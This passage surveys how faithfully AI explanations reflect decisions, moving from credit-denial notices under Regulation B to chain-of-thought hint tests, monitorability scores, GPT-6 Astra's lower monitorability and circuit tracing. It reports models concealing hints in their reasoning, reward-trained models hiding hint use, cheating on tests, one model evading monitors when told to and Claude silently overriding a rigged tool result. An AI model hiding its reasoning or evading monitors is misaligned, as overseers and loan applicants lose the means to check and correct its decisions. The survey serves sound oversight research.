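Babic and Cohen give the example of a Canadian bill from 2022, which never became law. It would have required organisations to explain automated decisions by giving "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". If Babic and Cohen are right, a company could have run SHAP, sent out the factors it listed and appeared to comply, without anyone knowing whether those factors had led to the prediction.

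They prefer models that people can read, such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees. Unlike Rudin, who finds that readable models usually lose little accuracy, they warn that in some fields, including parts of medicine, the best-performing systems cannot be made readable. They think lawmakers should face this trade-off instead of pretending that post-hoc explanations avoid it.

Their three faults are not equally serious. An explanation produced after the decision can still be true. Two different lists of reasons can also both be accurate, as with the two selection methods that the CFPB allows. Differing lists are a problem for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but a counterfactual that the lender has checked would help her. Insincerity is the most serious charge, and how far it is justified depends on how often a particular method gives the wrong reasons for a particular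 model.

A notice that gives the wrong reasons also breaks Regulation B, even if it looks compliant, so the criticism applies more to the rule's enforcement than to its wording. An applicant or regulator who sees only the notice cannot tell whether it gives the actual reasons. Shanklin and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies can exploit the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations by choosing ones that are hard to contest.

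The case for keeping the duty starts with Congress's reasons for creating it. The Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the original rationale that having to explain their decisions would discourage lenders from discriminating. Applicants would also learn why they fell short, such as a recent job change. The CFPB adds that applicants could correct a decision based on wrong information.

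These purposes need different degrees of accuracy. If a lender has recorded a debt that an applicant has already repaid, a notice that mentions debts gives her a reason to check, even if it is wrong about how much they mattered. Notices that are usually right would help many such applicants, who would lose that help if lawmakers abolished the duty because the notices were imperfect. Errors undermine deterrence more easily, because a lender that relies on sex will not be discouraged from doing so if its software consistently reports income instead.

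Abolishing the duty would also reward lenders for choosing models that nobody can explain. While the duty exists, lenders bear the risk of using such models, so they have a reason to choose readable ones or to test their explanations. Babic and Cohen prefer readable models, and a strict rule requiring lenders to give their actual reasons therefore makes that goal easier to achieve.

Someone other than the lender still has to check the explanation. In Europe, the Court of Justice's ruling on trade secrets could help, because a data protection authority that receives details of the scoring method can compare them with what the company told the applicant. Running the model on altered applications would make the check more thorough, but the ruling does not expressly give the authority that power.

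## How faithful are the explanations available for large language models?

Most of the tests described so far suit models with a fixed list of inputs, such as income and postcode. A large language model can instead take a whole loan file as input, including the applicant's letter and an email from the branch manager, and nobody can list every factor in such a file in advance. If the model recommends refusing the loan, an overseer can try to find out why by reading its chain of thought or by using tools that turn its internal activity into diagrams or words.

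### Testing the chain of thought with hints

A tester who cannot list every factor can add one and see whether the chain of thought reports it. Suppose a model recommends approving a loan. The tester adds a line to the file saying that the branch manager would refuse, and runs the model again. If the recommendation changes to a refusal, the line probably caused the change. She then checks whether the reasoning mentions the branch manager. If it discusses only the applicant's debts, it has omitted the factor that made the difference. Over many questions, this gives a rate:

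acknowledgement rate = answers changed by the hint whose reasoning mentions it ÷ all answers changed by the hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an authority's supposed answer could sway models without being mentioned in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When hints changed the models' answers, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a reliable sign of completeness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

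Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 models he classes as open-weight, meaning their developers have published the parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29 per cent of those they could have changed. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

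The rate also depends on the kind of hint. Across all the models, it was only 53.9 per cent for hints that invited the model to agree with somebody's opinion, a cue that a real loan file might contain. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), faithfulness also depends on where a cue appears and how explicit it is.

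The measured rate of faithfulness depends on the classification method. Young reports that three automated methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

How much an overseer learns also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. Only the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 55.4 per cent of cases, only the answer did in 0.5 per cent, neither did in 11.8 per cent, and both did in the remaining 32 per cent or so. Someone reading the chain of thought would therefore have seen the hint mentioned in almost 88 per cent of cases, compared with about a third for someone reading only the answer. A loan officer who receives a summary without the reasoning behind it is in the same position as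 someone who reads only the answer.

Models also produce unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint, though *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds this at relatively low rates. In some solutions, the model reached its answer by an illogical shortcut and presented it as a proper step. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own solutions to grade, it flagged all 13 in which people had confirmed such a shortcut. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of these errors. But Claude also raised 40 false alarms among the 69 questions it graded, so this result is weak evidence of awareness.

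### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

The hint test detects omissions. A chain of thought can also contain steps that made no difference to the answer, and a reader who takes them for the model's reasons is in effect misled about why it gave that answer. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by cutting short the reasoning of Claude models or inserting mistakes into it. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially by task.

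Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, attribute much of this variation to difficulty. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. If the model followed the error to a wrong answer, the written step had affected the outcome.

| Questions | Gemma's accuracy without interference | Continuations that followed the planted error |
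|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

This comparison is not quite fair, because the errors in the mathematics questions were wrong numbers or operations, while the other errors were misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore also planted numerical errors in a difficult arithmetic task, and the model followed 64.5 per cent of them. Difficulty had far more effect than the type of error.

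Jia and Mu conclude that monitoring has a structural problem, because on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, so reading it reveals nothing, and on hard tasks the error spreads before a monitor can intervene. Both claims go too far. A model that gets past a planted error may still depend on the steps it writes itself. And if a loan officer reads the reasoning before the bank acts on it, she can still stop the error. The models tested were also small, and one that its developers had trained specifically for reasoning followed planted errors much less often. Jia and Mu note that they tested whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text describes the calculation inside the model.

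### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Putting a calculation spread across a whole network into sentences necessarily leaves something out. Many chains of thought that failed the hint test, more than half in some models, passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger computing budget.

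Whether this defence succeeds depends on the reader. An engineer checking whether a calculation is sound can use a chain of thought that leaves out a hint, but an applicant the bank refused because of the branch manager's remark cannot use one that leaves out the remark. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique present it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

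METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, studied what a reader can learn from reasoning that may be unfaithful. It published the experiment in August 2025 and summarised it in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Models received questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and an automated monitor read their reasoning to determine whether they had used the clue. When a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for the monitor to determine this.

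A model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it. If the file says that the manager would refuse, the model can adopt that answer in one step. If the clue is a long calculation, the model may have to write down intermediate results to use later, and a monitor can read them. Low acknowledgement rates for simple hints therefore don't show that a monitor would miss a complicated process. When METR used an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, the review detected many cases of cheating in METR's tests and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

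This is more reassuring about elaborate plans than about prejudice. A model can mark down an applicant for having a foreign name without writing out its reasoning, and people who oversee loan or benefit decisions are often looking for factors that simple.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes using a language model to grade whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer (coverage). This check does not require planting hints in the prompt. Several leading models scored well. But high coverage does not show that the stated reasoning produced the answer, since a complete argument for refusing a loan would have full coverage even if the model had taken its answer from the manager's email.

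### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tracks what it calls monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer properties of a model's behaviour from the material it sees. Guan and colleagues published the company's set of tests in December 2025. In each test, a model performs a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

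- In an intervention test, the evaluators change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, the evaluators can measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict it.

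The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

g-mean² = share of positive cases the monitor detects × share of negative cases it correctly clears

A monitor that detects 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25. Unlike plain accuracy, the score does not rise just because cheating is rare. But it weights missed cheating and false alarms equally, so a monitor that detects 90 per cent of the cheating and clears 60 per cent of the honest work scores 0.54, the same as one that detects 60 per cent and clears 90 per cent.

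When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

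In two of the tests, on destructive actions and on health questions involving a patient's opinion, the gap remained even when Astra wrote at length. The evaluators' change shifted Astra's answers as a group, but Astra gave seemingly independent reasons for each one, so someone reading a single chain of thought would probably miss the influence.

On the same health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the added material more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement in faithfulness. This result also means an overseer cannot assume that the pattern in the open-weight models, where the reasoning revealed more than the answer, always holds.

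OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. It cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks such a model can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. METR's experiment is therefore less reassuring, because its result applies only where a model needs to write to succeed. A newer model may write little for a monitor to read on a problem that made an older model write out its steps. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to.

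Fortune (2026) reports that a design change means that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised The Information, which first reported the change, for causing undue alarm. OpenAI says it is quite confident that design changes do not explain Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. This claim does not rule out that the design hides some of Astra's reasoning from readers.

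### What an overseer can conclude from a chain of thought

The acknowledgement rates are averages for particular models and hints, so an overseer cannot use them to determine the error in the particular chain of thought they are reading. Nobody has proved a useful bound on that error either. Young cites Tanneru and colleagues, who argue that faithful reasoning is inherently hard to achieve and verify.

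If the branch manager's wish for a refusal appears in the reasoning, the overseer has good grounds to investigate. If it does not appear, it may still have influenced the decision, just as birthplace could when the benefits officer's software left it out. How much she can conclude depends on the acknowledgement rate, which is how often the reasoning mentions an influence that was present. Suppose the manager's remarks decide 100 of 1,000 refusals and appear in the reasoning only when they decided the case. If the reasoning for a refusal does not mention them, the chance that they decided it falls from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent at an acknowledgement rate of 40 per cent, and to about 1 per cent at a rate of 90 per cent. Young's lowest and highest rates were close to these two, so a lender would have to measure the rate for its own model and for the factors it cares about.

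The overseer also needs access to the full text of a model's reasoning. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for OpenAI, it had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison because it could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

### Tracing a calculation inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, is a method for following a calculation through these activations. Researchers train a second network to imitate parts of each layer using a large set of features. Each feature becomes active for something a person can often name, such as a number ending in 91. Researchers then substitute this network for the original parts to create a replacement model that people can partly read.

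The replacement is a rough surrogate for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues reported that their best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To explain a particular output, they therefore add back whatever the features failed to reproduce at each layer and word. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

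Researchers draw the calculation as an attribution graph, in which lines show how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output. The added corrections appear as error nodes, which have no labels because nobody knows what they represent. If much of the output depends on error nodes, the reader can see that the explanation is missing a lot.

Few other explanations show what they miss in each case, but error nodes show only what the features failed to reproduce. The method takes as given which earlier words the model attended to at each point, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to them, and no error node marks this omission. The corrections also force the outputs to match those of the original model, so the match isn't evidence that the features work as the original does.

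Researchers test that separately by intervening in the original model. If the graph shows that a feature led to the output, suppressing the feature should change the output as the graph predicts. Researchers can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit alone still produces the behaviour, or disable the circuit to see whether the behaviour stops. These tests are the internal counterparts of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and they have a similar weakness, because the result can depend on what researchers substitute for the disabled parts.

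An explanation can be right about what information is present inside a model and still be wrong about how the model uses it. An experiment by Jia and Mu shows why intervention is necessary to tell the difference. They trained simple classifiers to predict from Gemma's activations whether the model would follow a planted error. The classifiers did well, so the activations contained the relevant information. But when Jia and Mu pushed the activations in the direction that one of these classifiers used, over 11,556 runs, the model's behavior did not change. Pushing in eight directions at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error.

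Jia and Mu say that circuit tracing can distinguish a faithful account of a calculation from a rationalisation, but that it takes a lot of work and covers only individual examples. The error nodes measure what is missing from each graph, but they don't show how often graphs mislead their readers or set a proven limit on the harm that the unexplained parts could do. An engineer investigating one serious failure can use a graph to find a probable cause and then test it by intervention, but a loan officer with 40 applications to review in a morning doesn't have time to do this.

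### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces text instead of graphs. Their team at Anthropic had no correct descriptions of activations to train on, so they trained two language models together. One, the verbaliser, reads an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close:

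variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it reproduces every activation exactly. The versions Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated score between 0.6 and 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. The descriptions stay readable because both models first learn from written summaries of text, and a penalty then discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from that style.

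The descriptions have led to real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned the language well before the model began to write in it, as if the model had identified the user as a foreign speaker. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found English translations of questions paired with answers still in the original language.

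In another case, a user asked Claude to solve a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have assumed that the figure came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that both figures had influenced the answer, but that 491 had more influence.

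Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify causes of the model's output. Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between the two to Claude's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

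### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often right than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. An overseer could use these signs to judge individual claims, but the deletion test in particular is too noisy to settle whether any one claim is true.

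In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in the four verbalisers that Anthropic released for publicly available models. They had a language model divide each description into separate claims and check them against the text the original model had been reading. To measure how informative the descriptions were, they also had a language model read only the description and pick the passage's real continuation from ten options.

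| Model described | Claims contradicted or not supported by the text | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can be informative even if most of its claims are unsupported, because false details can still convey the right theme. If it names the wrong king from the right dynasty, a reader can still tell what the passage is about. But an overseer may need the details to be right. One description of a sentence about the performer Jonn Hart gave three different false versions of his real name. A description of a loan file could be just as confidently wrong about whether the applicant had gone bankrupt.

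These percentages show how seldom the text confirms what a description says, but not how many of the unconfirmed claims about the model are false. If a description correctly reported that the model was about to refuse the loan, the claim would still count as unsupported unless the file said so.

The two teams disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three other models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which verbalisers with different starting points reached similar reconstruction scores, but some gave much less plausible descriptions than others. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a description is true.

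Lek and colleagues prove that the score can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. The reconstructor has to commit itself to a single direction. If every activation has length 1, then:

lowest average squared error = 2 − 2 × length of the average of the remaining possibilities

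Left and right cancel out, so their average has length 0 and the error is 2, the same as with no description. The verbaliser therefore gains nothing by ruling out half the possibilities. Lek and colleagues propose also giving the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation. If the blurred copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" shows that "right" is correct, and the description earns a reward. In tests on three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. But an unsupported claim can still earn a reward if it helps predict the activation.

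A description can also reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge, because the verbaliser is itself a language model and may fill in what the activation does not contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods of this kind by teaching the original model facts that the verbaliser did not know. The results suggest that verbalisers may fail to answer questions correctly unless the answer is in the input text. If so, an overseer who has the loan file would learn nothing from the description that she could not have read in the file.

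Claims about influences that the model has not written down would help a human overseer most, but they are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied descriptions suggesting that Claude had identified a situation as a test without saying so. They could not observe whether this was true, so they made the tests more realistic and found that the descriptions mentioned testing less often. The descriptions flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. This is good evidence that the descriptions, taken together, respond to something real, but it does not show that a particular description is accurate.

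The software can calculate a reconstruction error for every description, but this error measures how well the words predict a list of numbers, not whether they are true. The rates of unsupported claims are averages, and nobody has proved a bound like the one Yan and colleagues found for the labels of single neurons. An investigator can use the descriptions as leads, as Anthropic did with the translated training data. But the descriptions are not reliable enough to appear in a refusal notice, and they can be as specific and wrong as the reasons people gave in the choice-blindness experiments.

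Suppose a description suggests that a lender's model associated an applicant's name with a foreign country. The lender can check whether the name mattered by changing it, as with a postcode, but it has to run the model several times with each name because a language model may give different answers to the same file. If the model rejects the application equally often under both names, the description may have been wrong, or the model may have made the association without using it. The lender can answer the applicant's complaint about her name without knowing which is true.
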